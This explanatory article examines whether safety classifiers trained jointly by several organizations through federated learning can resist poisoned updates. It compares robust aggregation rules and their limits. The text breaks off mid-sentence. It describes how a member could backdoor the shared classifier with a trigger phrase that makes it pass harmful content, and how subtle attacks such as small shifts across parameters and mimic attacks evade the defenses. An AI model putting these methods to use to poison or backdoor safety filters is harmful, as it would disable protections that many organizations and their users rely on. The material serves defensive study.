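# Can safety training pooled across organizations resist poisoned contributions?

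## What is pooled safety training, and how could a member poison it?

In pooled safety training, several organizations train one safety model together while each keeps its data to itself. The model is usually a classifier that labels prompts, responses, posts or web addresses as harmful or acceptable. Each member trains a copy on its own examples and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update, to a coordinator, which merges the updates into one new version and returns it to everyone. The usual method is federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 for mobile phones. Since no member can inspect another's data, a malicious or careless member can damage the classifier they all rely on.

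### Why organizations want each other's examples

A company that runs a chatbot can use a safety classifier to screen the user's prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard, which Meta released openly in 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter language model further trained for this job. WildGuard, another open classifier, detects malicious prompts, unsafe responses and refusals. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard's training set held 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, labeled in 13 risk categories.

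Recent classifiers can be much smaller. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters and reached an average F1 of 82.9 out of 100 on public benchmarks. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful content (a false negative) or flags acceptable content (a false positive). *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 84.9 for a 3-billion-parameter model on its own set of benchmarks. Classifiers with scores in the eighties still make many errors of both kinds.

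More varied examples are one remedy, but an organization can collect only the attacks that reach it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded more than 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, and any one bank or browser maker sees only some of them.

Organizations often cannot hand over the examples. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, name confidentiality and legal constraints as the usual obstacles, and add that even a single company may be unable to combine its data from different regions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that business sensitivities, along with privacy, also hinder cooperation on detecting malicious web addresses.

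The law is strictest for child sexual abuse material. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who may use it and how, mainly under US law. Reporting hotlines and law enforcement may hold the material and train detection models on it. AI developers may do neither, with narrow exceptions, but they may use hashes, which are digital fingerprints that match known files. Accurate classifiers need data from real offenders, which most organizations lack. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) further restrict the use of children's data.

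Federated learning removes the need to transfer examples, but each member must still have the right to train on the examples it holds. Joining a group does not give a developer the right to train on abuse imagery if it did not already have it. A hotline might in principle train on that imagery and contribute the resulting update.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed. Technical papers call the members "clients" and the coordinator the "server". A round has five steps:

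1. The coordinator chooses who takes part. In a small group of organizations this is normally everyone.
2. It sends them the current model and the training instructions.
3. Each member trains its copy. It takes a small batch of its own examples, measures how far the model's labels are from the correct ones, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the rest of its data. The difference between the parameters afterwards and before is the member's update.
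4. The coordinator collects the updates and averages them, with more weight for members that have more examples.
5. It applies the average to the shared model and begins the next round.

The last two steps amount to one line:

**new model = old model + step size × average of the members' updates**

In symbols, w′ = w + η · (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₖΔₖ) / n, where w is the old parameters, w′ is the new parameters, η is the step size, Δ₁ is the first member's update, n₁ is its number of training examples, k is the number of members, and n is the total number of examples. With a step size of 1, the formula gives the original method, in which the new model is the weighted average of the members' models.

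Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a useful network if they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, training pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the pair started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Step 2 ensures that the networks start from the same parameters in every round.

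The procedure has two limits that affect security. First, an update can leak information about the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model based on word counts, the update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Groups can respond with secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the coordinator only the combined update, but the coordinator can then no longer examine suspicious contributions individually. Second, members have to trust the coordinator, since anyone who takes control of it can alter the shared model directly.

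### What organizations pool today

Mozilla.ai has published a small working example, fed-phish-guard, described in *Federate Phishing Detection*. The system uses federated averaging to train a classifier that detects phishing web addresses. The classifier processes each address as raw bytes, which helps it catch tricks such as a "1" in place of the "l" in "paypal". The addresses people visit stay on their devices, which send only model parameters.

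The published results come from a simulation on a single machine, with ten clients, three rounds and about 83,000 addresses per client. The federated model labeled 95.2% of addresses correctly, against 98.4% for a model trained centrally on all the data, so it made about three times as many errors. Part of that gap may be due to less training, since the central model made 20 passes over the data and each simulated client made at most three. The simulation also favored the federated model by giving every client a random, balanced share of the addresses. Real users in different regions meet different phishing campaigns, as Mozilla.ai acknowledges. The published results include no malicious client, and the project combines updates with the ordinary weighted average. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that FGLGuard, a research prototype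 for teams of AI agents, came closer to central training in its tests.

Larger collaborations mostly share finished products. The best funded is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that started with $28 million, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that ROOST's partners agree to use the common tools and contribute code back, and that the game platform Roblox gave it an open model for detecting abuse. The child-safety software in ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, released in June 2026, runs on each platform's own servers. ROOST also launched a "model community" for open safety classifiers around OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, according to its post *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. In each case one organization trains the classifier and the others download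 it. They still have to trust the developer, but they know who it is and can test a fixed model before adopting it.

Other groups exchange tools or information. Members of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, test and refine one another's software, most recently at a hackathon described in the coalition's *Initiate 2026*. Kale and colleagues urge AI providers to join data-sharing programs of this kind so that more of them can learn from adversarial prompts. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes the chipmaker Nvidia, announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The exchange is a plan for trading threat intelligence and doesn't involve training a shared model.

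The leading AI developers have also begun to cooperate. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but two senators had proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

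The main project to emerge so far is a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Neither report lists joint training among the body's functions. As of early December 2026, no public consortium of frontier developers trains a safety classifier by federated learning, so evidence about how such a consortium would cope with a bad member has to come from experiments.

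### A few organizations or millions of phones

Many of those experiments were designed with phones in mind, and a consortium differs from that setting. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes "cross-device" training, with up to millions of mobile devices, from "cross-silo" training among organizations, usually fewer than a hundred. Avent and colleagues estimate that the coordinator in a typical phone system picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round from a population of at least a million. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the coordinator does not know its identity. An organization has a stable identity and can contribute to every round.

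A single bad participant therefore matters far more in a consortium than in training across phones. If all participants have equal amounts of data, one phone among 5,000 carries 0.02% of the weight in one round, while one company among ten carries 10% in every round. A malicious company also receives the current model each round, so it can check how well its last attack worked and adjust the next one.

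An advantage of the small group is that its coordinator knows who sent each update, unless secure aggregation hides this, and can compare a member's behavior across rounds. The coordinator can also demand an explanation or expel the member, which is impractical with an anonymous phone.

### How a member can do harm

An attacker can corrupt the examples or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker uses wrong examples or labels but runs the training procedure as agreed. For instance, they might label a few thousand phishing addresses as safe. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself or the local training that produces it, and can calculate parameters that have the effect they want.

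Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning. As Avent and colleagues note, an attacker could directly send any update that poisoned data would produce, so a defense that stops every poisoned update also stops poisoned data. But a defense that has passed tests only against wrong labels may still fail against an attacker who designs the update by hand. Data poisoning is open to more people, however. Someone outside the consortium could corrupt a member's labels by flooding its abuse-reporting system with false reports, without breaking into anything.

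Attackers also differ in what they want from the shared classifier:

- **General damage.** The classifier gets worse across the board. Members have a fair chance of noticing, since each can test a new version on examples it has kept aside.
- **Targeted false positives.** The classifier starts to flag particular acceptable content, such as a competitor's web address or the posts of one political group. Overall accuracy may barely move.
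- **A backdoor that causes false negatives.** The classifier works normally until an input carries a feature of the attacker's choosing, the trigger, and then passes harmful content as acceptable.

Avent and colleagues illustrate the backdoor with images. An attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird", and the trained model then labels any green car with that mark a bird. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the model labels every green car a bird without anyone altering the picture. In a safety classifier, the equivalents would be an odd phrase that makes it pass any harmful request, or a whole subject, such as a particular poison, on which it passes dangerous questions.

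For a safety classifier, the backdoor is probably the worst of these outcomes. If none of 10,000 test prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Researchers therefore separately report the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. In a consortium, the same trigger phrase would work against every member's products.

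A bad update can come from an honest organization. An intruder who controls a member's training servers can send poisoned updates under that member's name, with the benefit of its good record. Simple mistakes can do similar harm, and Avent and colleagues list software bugs and unreliable labels among the failures to expect even without an attacker. If a programming error swaps the codes for "harmful" and "acceptable" at one company, its updates will push the shared model in the wrong direction every round.

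Honest members can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Aegis-Guard, a classifier derived from Llama Guard, comes in a "defensive" and a "permissive" version, according to *ExpGuard*. Two honest companies that favored different versions would send conflicting updates on the same borderline prompts.

Ordinary averaging doesn't protect against any of this. Suppose ten members have equal amounts of data, the step size is 1, and nine of them want to raise a certain parameter by 0.02. The tenth, an attacker, wants to lower it by 0.08 and so sends an update of −0.98. The ten updates add up to −0.80, so their average is −0.08. The same calculation works for every parameter and any target, provided the attacker can estimate what the others will send.

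A subtler attacker could lie about the size of its dataset, which the coordinator cannot see. If nine members report 10,000 examples each and the tenth claims 90,000, the tenth receives half of the total weight without sending an unusually large update. Limiting the size of updates and the weight of any one member would block these crude attacks. Robust aggregation rules go further by replacing the average with an alternative such as the median or the trimmed mean.

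## How do the median, the trimmed mean and similar rules limit one member's influence?

A robust aggregation rule compares the members' updates with one another and limits the effect of any that lie far from the rest. It needs no access to anyone's data, but it works only if most members are honest and the honest members' updates are roughly similar. Researchers call a member "Byzantine" if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. They usually assume that Byzantine members see every honest update and plan together.

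### Ten members and one parameter

Suppose ten members each send a proposed change to one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and so on up to 1.4. The coordinator wants to recover their mean, 1.05. The other two are attackers who each send −50, which lowers the mean of all ten to −9.16.

Changing the members' weights would not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that every fixed weighted sum that includes the attacker has this weakness. The rules below therefore combine updates in other ways.

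To compute the **coordinate-wise median**, the coordinator sorts the members' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of members is even. In this example the middle two are 0.9 and 1.0, so the result is 0.95. The median can withstand any number of attackers below half, so up to four among ten members, and the coordinator does not have to guess how many there are. In its basic form, each member counts once, so a member gains nothing by overstating the size of its dataset.

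To compute a trimmed mean, the coordinator discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Discarding two from each end leaves values from 0.7 to 1.2, with a mean of 0.95. The coordinator must discard at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, so it needs an upper limit on their number. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested the rule in a small simulation on synthetic data with 20 institutions. With 30% trimmed from each end, the defense failed as the malicious share approached 30%.

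The attackers could send −5,000 instead of −50 without changing either result. They could also send 0.7, a value that an honest member sent too, and both rules would still give 0.95. Very high values would give 1.15. Two attackers can therefore move this parameter by 0.1 in either direction, and they don't need extreme values to do it. The robust rules prevent the large error that −50 causes in the plain mean, but when the attackers send 0.7, the plain mean is 0.98, which is slightly closer to the honest mean than either robust result.

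**Norm clipping.** The norm of an update is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coordinator sets a maximum length C and shrinks any longer update to fit, using the formula

**clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of the update)**

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit C to length C, then takes the ordinary mean. With C = 1.5, the honest values stay as they are, each attacker's −50 becomes −1.5, and the mean is 0.54. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that if no honest update is longer than C, clipping leaves them all intact, and attackers who make up a share α of the members contribute at most α × C to the mean. The damage grows with the number of attackers, with no sharp threshold. C is hard to choose because a high limit lets attackers shift the mean further, while a low one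 shrinks honest updates.

The **geometric median** treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a weighted version, which minimizes a₁‖z − w₁‖ + … + aₖ‖z − wₖ‖, where w₁ is the first member's update, a₁ is its weight, k is the number of members and ‖·‖ means length. A point's pull on z does not grow with distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending −5,000 instead of −50. For a single parameter the rule reduces to the ordinary median, and any value from 0.9 to 1.0 qualifies. The protection requires that attackers hold less than half of the total weight. If weights follow reported dataset sizes, a member that overstates its size enough to hold more than half the weight can decide the result alone.

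Blanchard and colleagues proposed **Krum**, a rule that selects one member's update and discards the others. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the k − f − 2 updates nearest to it, where k is the number of members and f is the number of attackers to guard against. It then selects the update with the lowest score. With ten members and f = 2, each score covers the six nearest updates.

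Two colluding attackers would defeat a simpler version of Krum that scored each update by the sum of its squared distances to all the others. One could send −50 and the other −4.62, which is then the mean of all ten values. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule would select −4.62. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score. When both attackers send −50, Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1, which tie for the best score. When both send 0.7, it returns 0.8, a larger error than the median makes.

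Krum's guarantee requires k > 2f + 2, so it covers at most three attackers among ten members. It also requires honest updates to be close to the true gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest and how steeply it rises. With two attackers among ten members, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than one-sixth of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training nears its goal, so this condition is hardest to meet late in training. Larger batches of examples help because they make each honest update more accurate.

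**Multi-Krum** is a version of Krum that averages the m updates with the lowest scores, which keeps more of the honest information. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum, and they gave the first proof that it is robust. In their definition, each score covers the k − f nearest updates, including the update itself. With m = 8, the rule drops both attackers' updates of −50 and returns exactly 1.05. If the attackers send 0.7 instead, it drops the honest 1.3 and 1.4 and returns 0.89. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that a small change to the original procedure lets it tolerate any number of attackers below half.

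| Rule | Attackers it can withstand among ten | Result when two send −50 | Result when two send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | −9.16 | 0.98 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 2 (4 with more trimming) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | no fixed number | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Krum | 3 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 0.8 |
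| Multi-Krum, best eight | 4 (with adapted scores and a smaller m) | 1.05 | 0.89 |

### Why no rule survives a malicious majority

Suppose five members send values near 1 and the other five send values near −1,000. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest. A rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be badly wrong in at least one, and the attackers can make the gap as wide as they like. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error has no upper limit once attackers exceed half. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put the general limit at exactly half, which is the breakdown point of the best rules, beyond which they guarantee nothing. The coordinator can determine which group is honest only with outside information, such as its own trusted test examples or independent knowledge of who the members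 are.

The same ambiguity causes smaller errors when attackers are in the minority. Suppose two members send −1, six send 0 and two send +1. The mean of the honest members' values is −0.25 if the two attackers sent +1, and +0.25 if they sent −1. The coordinator cannot tell which is true, so the safest answer is 0, which is wrong by 0.25 either way.

Allouah and colleagues turn this into a measure of robustness. A rule has coefficient κ if, whichever k − f members are honest,

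**(distance between the rule's result and the honest mean)² ≤ κ × variance of the honest updates**

Here the variance is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. In the example the variance is 0.1875 and the squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the variance. No rule can have a coefficient below f / (k − 2f), which is also one third for two attackers among ten members. This lower limit rises to 0.75 for three attackers and 2 for four, so even the best rule gives only a weak guarantee when close to half the consortium is malicious.

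Multi-Krum does worse than this limit. If the two members at +1 move to 0.99, it drops the two at −1 and keeps the two at 0.99. If the attackers are at 0.99, the result is about +0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. Bareilles and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 1.33 when two of ten members are attackers and it averages eight updates. Their upper bound works out to about 4.4, compared with 7.8 for Krum.

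### What robustness costs when everyone is honest

A rule that discards or discounts unusual updates also loses honest information. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks as the number of attackers it must guard against falls, and with one attacker among 100 members it is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum stay near 1, because the middle of a set of honest values can differ from its mean even without an attack. Allouah and colleagues correct this by averaging each update with its nearest neighbors before applying the rule.

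Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. Half of the examples were one digit, a quarter were another, and the other eight digits were progressively rarer. They shuffled the data across 16 machines, none of them malicious, and each machine based its update on a single image per round. Updates from rare digits looked like outliers in every round. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, which is the score for learning the two common digits and ignoring the rest. The trimmed mean and a clipping rule were not limited to 75%.

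A safety classifier could have the same problem with rare kinds of harmful content. But the experiment was an extreme case, and members that compute each update from many examples would be more likely to represent the rare categories.

### How the error depends on data and model size

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how far the trained parameters end up from the best possible ones. Their proofs, like most in this field, cover a simplified procedure in which each member sends one gradient per round, whereas federated averaging lets members take many training steps first. Without constants, logarithms and the effect of model size, the error is of the order of:

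- **Median:** α/√N + 1/√(kN) + 1/N
- **Trimmed mean:** α/√N + 1/√(kN)

α is the malicious share of the members, k is the number of members, and N is the number of examples each member holds. (Yin and colleagues write m for k and n for N.) The term 1/√(kN) is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample of kN examples. The attackers add α/√N to that error. The median's extra 1/N arises because the median and the mean of honest values differ when the values are skewed.

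Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a lower error than α/√N + 1/√(kN). The trimmed mean matches that limit. The median does too if each member has at least about as many examples as there are members, which would be true in any realistic consortium.

By these formulas, a consortium of ten members, two of them malicious, with 10,000 examples each has an attackers' term of 0.002 and an ordinary term of about 0.003. Only the relative size of these figures is meaningful. If the group grows to 1,000 members and a fifth are still malicious, the ordinary term falls to 0.0003 but the attackers' term stays at 0.002. More honest data at each member does reduce the attackers' term, because honest updates then agree more closely, which limits how far attackers can shift the result.

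These results assume that every member draws its examples from the same source and that the error surface has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. For less regular surfaces, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove the same rates only for reaching a point where the gradient is almost zero, and the model at that point may not be good. The median also requires that honest members' gradients not be too lopsided, while the trimmed mean requires that extreme values among them be rare.

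Model size is a bigger obstacle. The median's guarantee applies only if the sum of α and several other terms stays below one half, and one of those terms is at least √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters. For ten members and a classifier as large as LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, that term is in the thousands, so the guarantee does not apply. The trimmed mean's guarantee does cover ten members, but its error limit grows in proportion to d. For a pooled safety classifier, then, the formulas are a guide to what helps, but they do not guarantee that training will succeed.

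*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) confirms that working on one parameter at a time is a weakness. If honest updates are assumed only to have limited spread in every direction, the median and the trimmed mean can have errors √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of parameters. For 395 million parameters, that factor is almost 20,000. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) does recommend both rules as simple, fast and effective for small models.

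More elaborate rules examine how updates vary along whole directions. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies one that tries every group of k − f members and averages the updates from the group whose updates vary least along their most variable direction. With thousands of phones there are too many groups to try, but with ten organizations, two of them attackers, there are only 45.

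The median and the trimmed mean both worked against a crude attack in experiments by Yin and colleagues. They divided handwritten digits among 40 machines and gave two of them wrong labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y. With the plain mean, the attack lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was data poisoning and was not designed to evade the defense.

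### Small shifts across many parameters

A more careful attacker stays inside the normal spread of honest updates. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack that shifts every parameter in a chosen direction by a limited number of standard deviations. The attackers do not need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and spread from the data of the members they control. The attack worked against the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan (which combines the two), and could also plant a backdoor.

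A small shift in every parameter works against Krum because, in a large model, honest updates lie farther from each other than from the shifted update. Suppose honest updates vary independently around their mean in each of d parameters, with standard deviation σ. Any two honest updates then differ by about 2dσ² in squared distance. Suppose both attackers send the honest mean shifted by half a standard deviation in every parameter. Their squared distance from an honest update is only about 1.25dσ², and their distance from each other is zero. Their updates therefore look more central than any honest update, and Krum selects one of them.

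No single parameter looks suspicious, but the shift's total length is 0.5σ√d, which is almost 10,000σ for 395 million parameters. Honest members' errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the coordinator averages them, but the attackers' shifts don't cancel in this way because they all serve the same purpose.

### Attacks that build up over many rounds

An attacker can also repeat a small shift in every round. Honest members' gradients partly counter it by pulling the model back toward the right value. If the attackers add a push b in each round and the honest pull is μ times the distance from the right value, the drift stops where the two balance, at a distance of b/μ. Training then appears to have finished, although the model has settled at the wrong value.

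Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule without memory, meaning one that ignores which member sent which update in earlier rounds. These include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the excess error never falls below the order of ασ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the error surface curves. The noise arises because each gradient is computed from a small random batch of examples. In any one round, a malicious shift can look like this noise. The difference appears only over several rounds, when the same members keep pushing in the same direction, and a rule without memory cannot detect that pattern.

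The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds of training, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it does not cover a group of ten with two attackers. The practical evidence for smaller groups comes from an experiment in which Karimireddy and colleagues trained a neural network on 25 machines to classify small photographs. When five of the machines used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy dropped significantly under every robust rule the researchers tried.

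Their remedy is momentum, a running average that each member keeps of its own gradients and sends in place of the latest one:

**new momentum = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × previous momentum**

With β = 0.9, this is roughly an average over the last ten rounds. Averaging cancels part of the random noise but does not remove a persistent malicious shift. A lemma in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) shows that, in the long run, the variance of the noise falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value, or about 5% for β = 0.9.

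In the ten-member example, the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.23. If they differ only because of noise, momentum reduces that standard deviation to about 0.05. Attackers who keep sending 0.7 are then almost seven standard deviations from the honest mean. To avoid standing out, they can send values within the narrower spread, but this moves the median by only about 0.02, down from 0.1.

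Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, when members' data come from the same source, combining momentum with a suitably robust rule lets the error shrink toward zero as training continues. In their experiments with photographs, momentum generally improved every rule they tested. The proof assumes that the same members are malicious throughout, which suits a consortium with stable membership. Each member must also keep its own running average. Applying momentum to the combined update at the coordinator does not serve the same purpose, because that update already includes the malicious shift.

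Centered clipping was introduced as a rule to use with momentum. The coordinator starts from a reference point, normally the previous round's result, and clips each member's difference from that point before averaging. With a reference of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the ten-member result is 0.94 even with the two attackers at −50. The rule is compatible with secure aggregation, but its proof covers at most one malicious member in ten.

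*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that gets around centered clipping. The attack uses the momentum that the coordinator broadcasts, which reveals the reference point for clipping. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) combined a faster form of momentum with robust aggregation rules and tested it on handwritten digits, against attacks designed to evade such rules. The combined method had the same vulnerabilities as whichever rule it used.

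### What recent theory adds

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that without momentum the lasting error is, in the simplest case, of the order of κσ² + κG², where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient, σ² is the noise, and G² measures how much honest members' gradients differ because their data differ. Momentum removes κσ² and leaves κG². They also proved that neither result can be improved in general for these methods, so a tighter analysis of the same methods would not remove the remaining error.

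Their experiments fit the theory. They trained image classifiers on 17 machines, four of them malicious, and tested four robust rules against three types of attack. Momentum reduced the error throughout, but it remained higher than when averaging only the honest machines' updates.

The approach now extends to Muon, a newer training method that processes momentum before using it to change the model. The analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* implies that a round is guaranteed to improve the model only if the gradient is more than twice as large as the error in the combined momentum, with a small allowance for the step size. A moderate error may therefore do little harm early in training, when gradients are large, but can stop progress near the end, when they are smaller.

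Boudou and colleagues compared how arbitrary updates and poisoned data affect a model's stability. A trained model is stable if it changes little when one honest example changes, and stable models tend to perform about as well on new data as on their training data. Attackers who only poison data add instability of the order of f/(k − f), which stays below 1 as long as they are a minority. If they can send arbitrary updates, the added instability can grow without limit as their share approaches half. They can then watch the messages and react to a tiny change in honest data, whereas poisoned examples are fixed before training starts. The proof covers only convex problems in which at least a third of the members are malicious, so the gap remains unproven for two in ten.

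All these guarantees depend on how many of the members taking part in a given round are malicious. If two of ten members are malicious and the coordinator hears from three chosen at random, the attackers form a majority of the three in about 7% of rounds, and the chance that this happens at least once in 50 rounds is about 97%. To address this, *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) has the coordinator store each member's last momentum and include it, suitably reduced, when that member is absent. In an image experiment with 20% of members malicious and only 10% taking part per round, this method kept training stable where earlier ones failed. A small consortium can more simply wait to hear from every member before it updates the model.

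## Can these rules tell a malicious member from one that is different or careless?

Robust aggregation rules assess an update by its distance from the others, but that distance does not show why the update differs. An honest organization may send an unusual update because its users, policies or labels differ from those of other members. Researchers call such honest differences heterogeneity.

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recorded the variation across 50 servers of Mastodon, a social network whose servers have separate owners and moderation rules. The posts were in 17 languages, about three quarters of them in English. Perspective, an automatic scoring tool, rated 7.5% of all posts as harmful, and 19.4% of those on the worst server. Thirteen of the servers banned bots. Labels were also uneven, as users decide whether their own posts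 need a content warning. Classifiers trained on these warnings did poorly, probably because people disagree about what is sensitive.

Companies would also differ in the kinds of abuse they see. A bank mostly sees phishing, a children's game platform sees adults grooming minors, and a chatbot developer sees requests for dangerous instructions.

### Two explanations for the same ten updates

Suppose that eight of ten members send +1 for some parameter and two send −1. If the two are malicious, the right answer is the mean of the other eight, +1. If they are honest, it is the mean of all ten, 0.6. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same output. An output of 0.8 is wrong by 0.2 either way, and any other output is wrong by more than 0.2 in at least one case. The median gives +1 and the plain mean gives 0.6, so each is exactly right in one case and wrong by 0.4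 in the other.

The unavoidable error grows with the disagreement. If the two members send −9 instead of −1, the error rises from 0.2 to 1. Momentum and larger batches do not help, because the two members' data really are different.

### The member that sees a rare harm

Suppose one member of ten encounters a new kind of extortion message. Its update raises a parameter by 1 so that the classifier will detect such messages, while the other nine have no examples and send 0. The plain mean is 0.1, so the classifier learns slowly. The median and the trimmed mean are 0 in every round, so the classifier never learns to detect the messages. Access to such knowledge is one of the main reasons to pool training, and here the robust rules discard it even though there is no attacker.

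In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) observed this effect in a version of their rare-digit experiment that put different digits on different machines. With 20 honest machines, the plain mean reached 98.8% accuracy and centered clipping matched it, while Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Larger batches would not have helped here, because a machine that holds only rare digits sends an unusual update however many images it uses.

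Attackers can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. In the "mimic" attack from the same paper, every attacker copies the update of one honest member, so that member's data count several times. When five of 25 machines were attackers and the machines held different digits, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 79% with the geometric median, compared with 93% for the plain mean. When all machines had similar data, every rule scored above 90%.

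*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested the rules on medical data from real groups of four and six hospitals or regions. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping gave the least influence to whichever member had the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease data, that member was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the patients. In the breast-cancer and skin-image data, larger members tended to lose more influence than smaller ones. A consortium therefore can't assume that a robust rule will reduce the influence of only its least important contributor.

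Losing an honest member can do more damage than an attack. Malkani compared runs in which the largest skin-image center attacked with runs in which it was absent. Under rules that give members equal weight, its absence lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and its poisoned updates lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8. (These averages exclude the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.) Weighting members by dataset size would keep more of the large center's knowledge, but that center held 53.4% of the training images, so it alone determined the weighted median and geometric median. When it attacked, its poisoned updates lowered accuracy under the weighted rules by 16 to 25 points.

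### How much disagreement the theory allows

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the argument from two explanations into a general lower bound. Let α be the malicious share and G² the variance of honest members' gradients. For any training method, there is a problem on which the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of the order of α × G², however long training lasts. The ten-member example is consistent with this bound. If all ten are honest, the variance is 0.64, and multiplying it by the suspect share of 0.2 gives 0.128. The unavoidable squared error is 0.04, about a third of that.

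The bound treats G² as a fixed limit on disagreement. In many problems there is no such limit, because members disagree more when the model is far from a good solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore use two numbers, G and B, which must satisfy

**average of ‖member's gradient − mean gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖mean gradient‖²**

where the average and the mean cover honest members only. G is the disagreement that can remain at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement can grow as the mean gradient grows. For example, if one member's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, the mean is θ/2 and each member is θ/2 away from it, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

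Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

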